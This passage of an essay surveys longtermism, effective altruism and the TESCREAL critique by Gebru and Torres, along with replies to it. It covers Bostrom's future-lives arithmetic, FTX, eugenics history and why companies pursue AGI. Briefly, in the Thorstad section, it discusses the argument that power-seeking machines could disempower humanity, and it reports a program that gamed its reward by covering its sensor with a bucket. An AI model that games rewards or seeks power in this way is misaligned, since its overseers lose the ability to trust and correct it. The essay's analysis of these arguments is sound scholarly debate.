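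Gebru had answered the order with conditions, including that Google name everyone consulted. Data Center Dynamics reports that she offered to resign after a suitable interval if the company refused, based on her account of an email that nobody has published. Google refused, accepted her resignation at once and cut off her account while she was on holiday. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Her departure looks more like a dismissal. She had offered to leave on a later date that she expected to negotiate, but Google chose the date itself and, according to Platformer, told her that her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

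More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Dean apologized for how he had handled the exit, NDTV reported, and Google announced changes to its personnel policies. It fired Mitchell the same week, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Kahn (2021), in Fortune, expected this to deepen doubts about Google's commitment to ethical AI. Mitchell appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits three Google researchers who are not named in the paper's author line.

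Longtermists had no part in this, but it left Timnit Gebru, the best-known researcher in AI ethics, convinced that companies would not tolerate criticism of their main product. She also needed funding from elsewhere. A year later she opened DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations, about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had pledged to OpenAI alone.

### The arithmetic of future lives

One reason a donor might pay for research on extinction rather than an audit of a court's software is a calculation in Bostrom's (2013) *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, therefore saves, on average, 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, far more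 than any charity could save by distributing malaria nets.

Bostrom considered this the cautious version. If people settle space and live as software, he put the minimum at 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even with only a 1% chance that this is right, he wrote, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His own figures give ten billion times more than that.)

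The multiplication is simple, so the result depends on its inputs. Bostrom states several of his moral assumptions: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject the last of these. They think we have strong reasons to make existing people happy but little or no reason to create new, happy people. On that view, nobody is deprived by never being born, and most of the 10^16 drops out of the calculation.

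Bostrom's calculation also assumes that if humanity escapes extinction now, it will survive for the whole billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated, partly because they neglect the risks that later generations will face. Bostrom says that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20%. If the risk were 10% in every century, humanity would last ten centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that would make 10^10 future lives, and the same tiny reduction in risk would save about a hundred people instead of a hundred million. Reaching anything like Bostrom's figure would require the risk to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there.

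Toby Ord gives the longtermist answer in *The Precipice*. He thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which it could become much safer, for example by spreading beyond one planet. This may be true, but the case for longtermism then depends on a prediction about technology and politics over millions of years. For many longtermists it also depends on AI, since they expect a well-designed superintelligence to remove most other dangers.

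### Objections to acting on the sum

Even someone who accepts the inputs might hesitate to act on them. If a large enough payoff justifies acting on any probability, however small, then a stranger can demand your wallet by promising to save a trillion trillion people with magic. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom wrote a paper about it, so longtermists recognized it early. The estimates also can't be tested, because no experiment could show whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction by 10^-8 or raised it.

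The usual reply is that the real probabilities are larger. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of asteroids, where astronomers can count large rocks, work out their orbits and estimate how much risk a survey removes. They can do this because there is a record of impacts to learn from. No such record exists for AI, and Bostrom concedes that estimates of total risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment".

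Unforeseeable side effects are another difficulty. Bostrom says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk than for the lives saved, and that this effect could be positive or negative. Efforts to prevent extinction could also raise or lower the risk. By Altman's account, even Yudkowsky helped bring OpenAI into existence. If an attempt to reduce a risk can increase it, the huge number of possible future lives multiplies the potential harm as well as the potential benefit.

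Critics worried most about what the sum could justify. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes existential risk seriously, imagined an intelligence chief telling the American president that someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity with a doomsday weapon. Nobody can find him, but a nuclear attack on the whole country would stop him and kill about 80 million people. One millionth of 10^16 lives is ten billion, so the arithmetic favours the attack. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) had made a related complaint about AI research, arguing that the goal of "beneficial AI" rests on an unstated utilitarian ethics, in which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total good. It added that familiar objections to utilitarianism reappear as technical faults, such as a machine that scores well by ignoring whatever its formula left out.

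Bostrom offers his rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb for choosing among ways to do good. He says it is "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral ends. MacAskill and Ord likewise say that people should not violate others' rights for the sake of the future. This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists endorse atrocities. It also means that people cannot decide what to do from the sum alone, and that the protection against atrocities comes from principles the sum leaves out.

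### The reply that needs no sum

Some people who fear AI say the whole dispute is irrelevant. If a catastrophe could kill everyone alive in the next few decades, they argue, you need no theory about the unborn to want to prevent it. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in 2022. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, starts from the equally simple idea that civilisation's first priority should be to survive.

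If we count only the eight billion people now alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, which would easily justify a large research programme. Reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 80 lives, which might or might not be a good use of the money. So the reply works if the danger from AI is substantial and somebody can reduce it noticeably, which is a question of evidence rather than ethics.

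Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes that evidence. A leading argument for high risk holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so very capable machines will tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that money is useful for nearly all his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. He says that anyone who expects extinction must show that machines will pursue power so strongly, and give so little weight to anything else, that they will permanently disempower humanity. He grants that training often produces flawed goals. One simple program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that these cases involve crude systems, and that language models would not make such mistakes.

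For example, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and explained why. This is the weakest step in his argument. The reply shows that the model can identify what people object to, which earlier theorists sometimes assumed a machine would get wrong, but not what a system would do when it has a task to finish and nobody is asking about its morals. His main point still stands, that the usefulness of power is not enough to support a very strong conclusion.

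### Critics who had been insiders

Émile P. Torres had once accepted most of this. Born in 1982, Torres grew up in Maryland in a fundamentalist evangelical family that talked about the Rapture, and attributes a lifelong interest in the end of the world to that upbringing. After losing their faith, Torres became a transhumanist and later a longtermist, wrote for the Future of Life Institute and published two books on existential risk, in 2016 and 2017. Torres says the institute pushed them out after they turned against its optimism about technology.

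In 2021 Torres published two widely read attacks on longtermism, in the magazines *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres argued that anyone who takes the sum seriously will treat the suffering of actual people as negligible, and often presented the choice as two buttons, one saving a billion living people and the other reducing extinction risk by an imperceptible amount. To support this, Torres quoted a line in which Bostrom calls the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Defenders pointed out that Bostrom had just called those events tragic for the people affected and was describing their effect on humanity's long-run prospects. They are right about the passage, but the 2013 calculation supports Torres's underlying complaint even without the quotation. Torres also disagrees with longtermists about extinction. Torres does not want it to happen,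 but thinks it would not be bad in itself if it came about without violence, for instance because people chose to have fewer children.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp still worked in the field, at Oxford and Cambridge, when they released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. The paper criticised the field for tying the study of extinction to what it called a techno-utopian approach, a mixture of transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism that few people share. Cremer and Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group was deciding which dangers threatened everyone and which remedies were acceptable. They did not object to studying extinction, but they wanted researchers to separate it from this philosophy and give the public more say, for example through citizens' assemblies.

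Their point about definitions is well founded. Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe. That would include a humanity that lived in peace for a billion years but never came close to the greatest possible control over nature, and it might include one that permanently ruled out altering human biology. When a longtermist calls for preventing existential risk, most listeners think of preventing deaths, but the term also covers the failure of a transhumanist hope. Cremer said afterwards that some colleagues had urged the pair not to publish because they feared donors would withdraw support.

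Mollie Gleiberman went further in *Effective Altruism* (2023), calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that the movement's public aim is to help the poor through evidence-based charity, but its core aim is to advance the technologies that Extropians wanted in the 1990s. She cites a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety and fair access. That same year, the Singularity Institute was telling donors that no other cause would do more good per dollar. The biologist Aubrey de Grey was similarly arguing that research against ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry.

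These documents show that some transhumanists used the arithmetic of effective giving before effective altruism had a name. They are weaker evidence that effective altruism was a disguise for transhumanism. Yudkowsky's writings show that he came to fear AI because he changed his mind about what it would do, before Hughes's advice could have had much effect. For years Open Philanthropy gave more to global health than to AI, which would be unlikely if global health were only a cover. Gleiberman also interprets warnings about a technology as "inoculation", a way of admitting its flaws in advance so that people will accept it. That may describe some laboratories, but if both praise and warnings count as promotion, it is hard to see how anyone could identify a sincere warning.

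### FTX and after

By 2022 effective altruism had a second very wealthy backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had followed MacAskill's advice to earn as much as possible and give it away, and had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, promised at least $100 million within the year for projects to improve the distant future. In September *Defective Altruism* (2022), published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, mocked the movement's name as self-righteous and added that its founders had used "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders" as a placeholder.

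Two months later, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried had passed it to his own trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a day after the Future Fund's staff resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried's philosophy may have contributed to the collapse. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the only one, and whether he would keep playing. With a few qualifications, he said he would. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so after ten rounds it is about 1.2, but the chance that any Earth is left is about one in 840. Someone who reasons like this might well gamble with customers' deposits. But a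 few days after the bankruptcy he agreed with a Vox reporter that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and many financiers have stolen from customers without any interest in future generations. The collapse is better evidence for Cremer and Kemp's worry that the field relied on a few rich people and had little power to check them.

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru used the scandal to criticize AI safety as a whole. *Wired* published the essay at the end of November, the same week OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argued that the movement's money and ideas had helped create a race, in the name of protecting humanity, to build harmful systems, including the large language models she had warned about at Google. *Views on AI aren't binary (2023)* records a related accusation from other ethics researchers, that wealthy people fear extinction because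 it is the one harm from AI that would also affect them.

The financial record partly supports her. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried and his associates put about $500 million into Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant, and expected to make money. Effective altruists helped start the race, but by 2022 it no longer depended on them.

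In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the archive of the Extropian mailing list, and he published an apology for an email he had sent to the list in 1996. Torres circulated the email. In it Bostrom, then a student, had written that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to illustrate how listeners would take such a remark. In his apology he called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views, then or since. He did not say whether he thought genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, writing that he would leave the question to people who knew more. Many readers, including some effective altruists, found that evasive. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

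One email by a student is poor evidence about a movement, but it related to a question Gebru had already raised with Torres. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalls that when she proposed writing a paper together, she was most interested in the connection between AGI and eugenics.

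## The TESCREAL thesis and the replies to it, 2023 to 2026

According to Truthdig, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series for the site called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". They first used it in public in March 2023. By that summer the *Financial Times* had discussed it and two left-wing futurists had called it a conspiracy theory. Gebru and Torres's paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, did not come out until April 2024, in the online journal *First Monday*.

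In the paper, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. They find it strange that so many people treat AGI as the obvious next step, since nobody agrees on what it is and, they argue, nobody can test the safety of a machine with no defined job. To find the motive, they studied the public statements and writings of people who invest in AGI, advocate it or are trying to build it. In the abstract, which DAIR reproduces, they conclude that the "normative framework that motivates much of this goal" comes from eugenics, the project of breeding better human beings.

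Gebru and Torres also hold that the seven ideologies have four things in common: the same historical roots and many of the same members, a story in which AGI brings either paradise or doom, the discriminatory attitudes of the eugenicists, and very rich backers. They explicitly limit their thesis to the people who set the goals and provide the funding, because many people who work on AI, and even on AGI, have never heard of these ideologies, as Globaia notes in its digest.

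The TESCREAL thesis contains several claims, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another. For example, the ideologies might descend from eugenics without being prejudiced today, or form one movement without being the reason companies build AGI.

### The line from Galton to the transhumanists

Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities, and that judicious marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted more children from people they considered fit and none from people they considered unfit, and governments mostly pursued the second aim. California forcibly sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model.

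Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics and stress that its supporters thought they were building a utopia. Galton wrote a novel, *The Eugenic College of Kantsaywhere*, about a society where people must pass tests before having children. The second wave began late in the twentieth century, when new genetic technologies raised the prospect of changing a person's traits within one generation. Parents and individuals, instead of the state, would now make the choice. Some defenders of this idea accept the old name, including the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who called his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*.

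In this account, transhumanism belongs to the second wave, and Julian Huxley connects it to the first. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", wrote in 1957 that the human species could transcend itself if it wished, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *Science of the Future*, a chapter from a history of eugenics, opens with his question from 1962 about what "man's conscious and purposeful efforts" could achieve, given that blind natural selection had already produced human beings from something like a virus. He was a committed eugenicist who hoped people would direct their own evolution. He had also co-written *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on Nazi race theory, so his eugenics differed from the Nazis'.

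It is harder to say how much the Extropians inherited from Huxley. The modern definition of transhumanism was More's, not Huxley's. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom edited, condemned forced sterilisation and the assumptions about race and class behind it. But Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk includes a short entry on "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation suffers. Galton's followers had the same worry. Bostrom thought the danger worth listing but dismissed it, because IQ scores had been rising for decades and evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other changes overtake it. Critics tend to leave out these reasons.

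The link to eugenics is much weaker for some of the other ideologies. In the abstract of the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to both twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism. Cosmism has little to do with Galton. Fyodorov wanted to resurrect everyone who had ever died, including the people eugenicists would have preferred not to be born. Effective altruism owes far more to a 1972 essay on famine by the philosopher Peter Singer than to anything Galton or Huxley wrote, and the Rationalists took most of their early material from psychology and probability theory. These groups are included in the genealogy mainly because some of their members were transhumanists.

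### What the ancestry proves

Even if the whole genealogy were correct, it would not follow that anyone should reject the ideas it leads to. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, writes in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) that Gebru and Torres point to real continuities of people and institutions, then infer that today's utopias will end in the horrors of the twentieth century. She objects that early eugenics was ordinary science for its time, not a perversion of it, so the connection is "too pervasive to function as a simple taint".

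Statistics is her best example. Galton devised the modern method of regression while studying heredity, and his followers Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of the rest of the discipline. Machine learning rests on their work, but so does every audit of a biased program, including the one Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018. Outside science, John Maynard Keynes was a director of the British Eugenics Society and William Beveridge, who designed the British welfare state, was a member, but few people would give up unemployment insurance for that reason.

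The same method can be used against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their language about millennial cults to early and mid-twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and Christian hopes of building God's kingdom on earth. It describes nearly everything Gebru and Torres say on the subject as an echo of those arguments. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that they are wrong about AGI, just as Huxley's presidency doesn't show that Bostrom is.

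Ancestry is instead useful for working out which old assumptions to look for. If someone today wants embryo selection because they think intelligent people are worth more than others, they have kept a premise of eugenics, which can be criticised directly. If they want it so that a child will not inherit a fatal disease, critics need a different argument. The distinction between state force and private choice also matters, though less than defenders of enhancement suggest. In a society that pays and respects some kinds of people much more than others, thousands of free choices by parents could still reduce the number of disabled people.

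Van Geuns sees a more direct connection between Galton and today's AI executives. In 1904 Galton said that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to take over the authority of religion. She thinks Altman and Andreessen imagine a similar transfer of authority, from human societies to company-owned machines, when they announce an age of intelligence. She is also wary of Torres's habit of calling these beliefs a "secular religion" to expose them, because people who set out to rescue believers from deception usually stop asking what attracts those believers.

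### Prejudice in the movement today

Gebru and Torres would answer that the old attitudes were passed down with the ideas. Part of their evidence is the Extropian mailing list, where Bostrom's 1996 email was not the only message of its kind. According to Globaia, leading figures on the list ranked races by intelligence that year, while other members feared that the press would label transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." The fear is poor evidence, since people can fear an accusation whether or not it is true. The rankings do show what some prominent members believed thirty years ago.

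The most damaging item is more recent. In 2023 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had written *Democratising Risk* with Luke Kemp, revealed that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a score for people called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". A candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. Work on poverty or climate change scored low, and work on AI scored highest. Race was not part of the score as Cremer described it, but an organisation, rather than a student on a mailing list, was testing a way to rank people by measured intelligence and by their usefulness to a plan for the far future.

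Gebru and Torres also find a preoccupation with IQ among the Rationalists, some of whose leading writers have cited Charles Murray with approval. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which argued that intelligence largely determines success in America and that genes may contribute to differences between races. The book's influence also reaches mainstream AI research. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that 52 academics had signed during the row over the book, and which also listed average IQs by race. The researchers may have wanted only the definition, but they could easily have found another. In 2007 Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which involves no IQ test.

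In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong, had drawn a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and several speakers it linked to racist or misogynist circles. Effective altruists argued on their forum for weeks about whether the organisers should have invited them. The episode suggests that parts of this community tolerate views that most universities and companies would not, and that many members dislike this.

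The paper's evidence does not show how common prejudice is in the movement, because it consists of quotations from prominent people, selected because the quotations are bad. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, about three-quarters of respondents were white and about 70% were men, but these figures don't measure their attitudes. Showing that the movement is unusually prejudiced would require comparing its members' attitudes with those of engineers, investors or philosophers in general.

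Gebru and Torres also claim that these attitudes result in AI systems that harm marginalised groups. The record of such harms counts against this claim. The face-classification programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested were commercial products from companies such as IBM, and the program that ProPublica examined in Florida came from a firm that sells software to courts. Nobody has connected these products to Extropians or longtermists. Their makers used unrepresentative or biased records and did not check the results carefully enough for different groups, mistakes that a company with any ideology or none could make.

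*Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticises AI safety for ignoring anti-Black racism, builds on Gebru and Torres but makes a claim that is easier to defend. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person as the model for all human beings. On this view, a laboratory can sincerely promise to benefit all humanity and still leave Black people out of its picture of humanity, even if nobody there holds the attitudes of 1909. One can look for signs of this in whom a laboratory consults and on whom it tests its products, without first settling what influence Julian Huxley had.

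### One movement or several

The claim that the seven ideologies form a single movement rests partly on overlapping membership. Globaia's data, which follow the paper's own table of affiliations, list eighteen leading figures under the seven headings. Only five appear under more than one: Bostrom under four, Yudkowsky under three, and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. These short lists miss some memberships (Goertzel, a cosmist, also took part in Extropian discussions), so the true overlap is larger. Even so, they show that the argument depends heavily on Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the only two of the eighteen who connect the futurist groups of the 1990s with the later Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists.

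People can also belong to the same organisation and disagree about what matters most. Goertzel was for a time director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2010 he published an essay arguing against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a proof of its friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. A membership list would group him with Yudkowsky despite this disagreement.

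Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, has made fun of the C in TESCREAL. "I've never in my life met a Cosmist," he said in December 2024 on the podcast episode *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka TBC episode*, joking that he was apparently great friends with them and helping them steer AI. The joke is fair about the present, since modern cosmism is close to being one man's manifesto and few people adopt the name. It is a weaker reply to Gebru and Torres, because the manifesto's author once directed research at the institute from which Habryka's own community grew, and also popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

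In the same conversation, Habryka conceded the more important point, that there was "a meaningful thing here", a large network that he calls the extended rationalist, effective altruist, AI safety and existential risk ecosystem. He said he could understand why outsiders wanted a shorter name, but he refuses to use TESCREAL because he thinks its inventors meant it to smear people. *Views on AI aren't binary* similarly described the acronym in 2023 as covering "distinct but overlapping communities", which is a much weaker claim than that they form one movement.

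The shared story of paradise and doom is better evidence for the TESCREAL thesis than shared membership, because it concerns what people believe. Pearce wrote in 1995 of abolishing suffering and then spreading "paradise engineering throughout the universe". Kurzweil expected an end to illness. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated doom as the default outcome if a machine has the wrong goals, but he hoped people would build one with the right goals. All three thought technology could remake existence. The story fits transhumanists, singularitarians, cosmists and many longtermists, but it fits effective altruism only in part, since a person can give a tenth of her salary for malaria nets without having an opinion about superintelligence.

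The most careful reply on this point is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer, published in June 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the acronym picks out something real. Although Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will strongly influence the future, and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would first notice that both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws.

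Brennan says Torres keeps confusing a set of premises that people argue from with a creed that they all hold. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. The confusion starts with the word "TESCREAList", which Gebru and Torres apply to anyone who appears to endorse any or all of the seven ideologies. If one is enough, the term includes an effective altruist who only donates to buy malaria nets, but if all seven are necessary, it includes almost nobody. Critics go wrong when they count members by the looser test and then attribute all of Bostrom's or Goertzel's hopes to each of them.

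Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, and the transhumanist James Hughes had gone further in a June 2023 essay that likened the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory. They argued that the attack lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Max More, for example, wanted spontaneous order and free markets, while Hughes wants public health services to provide enhancement. Sennesh and Hughes belong to an older left-wing tradition of hope in technology. The British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, both Marxists, were writing about artificial wombs and space colonies in the 1920s. Hughes is not neutral, since he founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2004.

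Gebru and Torres quote manifestos, speeches and grant announcements that anyone can look up, and the links they draw between people are mostly genuine. They don't allege a secret plan, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for their argument. Sennesh and Hughes are more nearly right about how the argument treats disagreement. Two camps denouncing each other would normally be evidence that they are not one movement, but Gebru and Torres present the accelerationists' promises and the doomers' warnings as two sides of the same coin. They should be able to say what evidence would show that the camps were separate. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject in July 2025 on *Are we living in fast times?*, an episode of the left-wing podcast Bungacast, where they took up questions including what is wrong with the acronym and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would be. They share the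 critics' dislike of billionaires' utopias but want a better utopia, whereas Torres wants no utopia of this kind.

Torres gave a partial answer in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). "Family disputes can be vicious," they said, but the people in them share nearly everything else. Torres counts effective accelerationism (e/acc) as part of the bundle, although it appeared in 2022 partly to mock effective altruism. Its followers want AI to be developed as fast as possible. Torres says that the two groups differ about timing, because many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence, but that both ultimately want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

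Brennan partly accepts the family comparison, telling Religion News Service that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. But they now describe a wider gap between Andreessen and people in AI safety than they did in 2024. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to let people live as immortals around a dismantled asteroid belt. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier essay, which said Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assumed the future would get very strange very quickly. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto supports the earlier essay, since it refers to an "intelligence takeoff".

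Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliked it, and that their second published paper criticized it. They became a transhumanist only later, and then a longtermist. Someone who has made that move can explain very well how one belief leads to the next, but may naturally assume that others have made it too. Many have not, including Brennan's effective altruists, who came to AI through concern about global poverty and never cared about living forever.

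### Whether the doctrine is dangerous

Torres calls TESCREALism "profoundly dangerous", on the grounds that people who believe paradise is at stake could justify nearly anything. Brennan devotes much of their essay to this charge, and points out that moral philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases, such as whether to tell the truth to a Nazi at the door, to find where principles and intuitions conflict. Most philosophers then ignore the results in their daily lives. Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found in a series of studies that professors of ethics behave no better than their colleagues.

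Effective altruists and Rationalists are unusual because they act on some of their conclusions, and Brennan admits that "there, of course, comes the danger". Brennan says that in practice nearly everyone stops somewhere, which the community calls "getting off the crazy train". One person accepts the argument about AI but not the argument that a larger population of less happy people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Another works on preventing engineered pandemics and gives a fifth of their income for malaria nets. Brennan concedes that hardly anyone can give a principled reason for getting off at one stop and not the next. Torres therefore still has grounds for worry, because a person without such a reason may one day go further.

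Brennan is persuasive on what the movement had done by 2024. Torres presents activities such as raising money, advising governments, talking to journalists and avoiding needless controversy as sinister, but every campaign does these things. Bankman-Fried's fraud was much worse, but effective altruists condemned it. Brennan does not consider the possibility that matters most to Gebru, that the movement may have done harm legally by helping to found and fund the companies now building AGI.

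Brennan ends the essay by criticizing Torres, who wrote in 2021 that people should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that half of all children once died before fifteen, that about 96% now survive, and that premature babies and people on ventilators depend on the control of nature that Torres deplores. This is a strong reply to Torres's 2021 statement. It does not answer the *First Monday* paper, because Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test, and do not ask anyone to give up technology.

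### Why companies build AGI

The claim about motive matters most for AI policy because, if true, it would help governments understand what motivates the people they are dealing with. Gebru and Torres support it largely with evidence about funding. Besides the early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI, they cite Anthropic, which raised $704 million within about a year of its founding. Most of that came from people they connect with the bundle: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also backed DeepMind.

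Some of the other financial links are weaker. Globaia's list of funding recipients names Elon Musk's company xAI as the recipient of $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose director advises xAI. A reader who glances at the list will think effective altruists funded Musk's laboratory.

The founders' own statements are better evidence of their motives than the identity of their investors. Altman has written that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", and he expects some kind of merger between people and machines. Religion News Service reports this along with Torres's view that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". Many of Anthropic's founders did have ties to effective altruism, and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. It would be odd to leave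 these ideas out of a history of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the thesis "highly polemical" in a 2026 email to Religion News Service and said it "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". He did not list them there, but examples are easy to find. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, in 1955, they already hoped to make machines use language and improve themselves. Gebru and Torres mention this proposal, which, like Turing's question of 1950, owed nothing to the Extropians. For decades the American military paid for much of the research. The neural networks inside today's models come from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted to understand how the brain learns.

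Lazar also said that few scholars had engaged seriously with the idea because Gebru and Torres "attack anyone who disagrees with them" on social media. Torres answered that the framework was still fairly new and that scholars were increasingly using it. They said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be upset about a powerful movement that is "outrageous, dangerous, often racist". Neither how Gebru and Torres treat critics nor the framework's growing use shows whether it is right about history, such as who founded OpenAI and why. Torres's published remarks do not answer Lazar's more important point, about the missing strands.

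Torres has since made a stronger claim. The 2024 paper said that these values motivate "much of" the goal of building AGI. The abstract of Torres's reference entry drops "much of" and describes the race as having "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". It also says the movement believes that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. The entry presents the framework as explaining the root causes of the race, whereas other critics study its consequences.

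Root causes are hard to establish, but one way to test the claim is to look at laboratories with different origins. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, has said since 2023 that his goal is AGI. Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to building it in January 2024, after watching OpenAI's success. Neither man belonged to the circles that produced DeepMind and OpenAI. The ideology may have spread to them, but it is at least as likely that they saw a rival with a very valuable product and wanted one too. The thesis is much better at explaining why a few people were trying to build AGI in 2010, when there was little money in it, than why so many companies are trying now.

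Torres's stronger version is also hard to reconcile with the views of Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres treat as one of the movement's central figures. Yudkowsky no longer wants anyone to build AGI as quickly as possible, and instead wants an international treaty to stop it, with military strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Torres replies, correctly, that Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman future later on. But a shared hope for the distant future cannot explain why a company trains a larger model this year. Torres treats timing as a dispute within the movement, yet it is most of what a government has to decide when considering whether to allow the next model.

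## The engineering argument against building AGI

A reader who rejects Gebru and Torres's historical argument about eugenics can still accept their engineering argument, which comes from Gebru's earlier work as a circuit designer. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she recalls that engineers read a component's datasheet before putting it into a circuit. The datasheet gives the component's test results and permitted uses, which might include railways but exclude life-support machines. Gebru and her colleagues proposed similar documents for datasets and AI models. She came to doubt that companies would write them voluntarily, since doing so properly might take five people instead of one and three years instead of a month. She wants a law that puts the burden of proof on the company.

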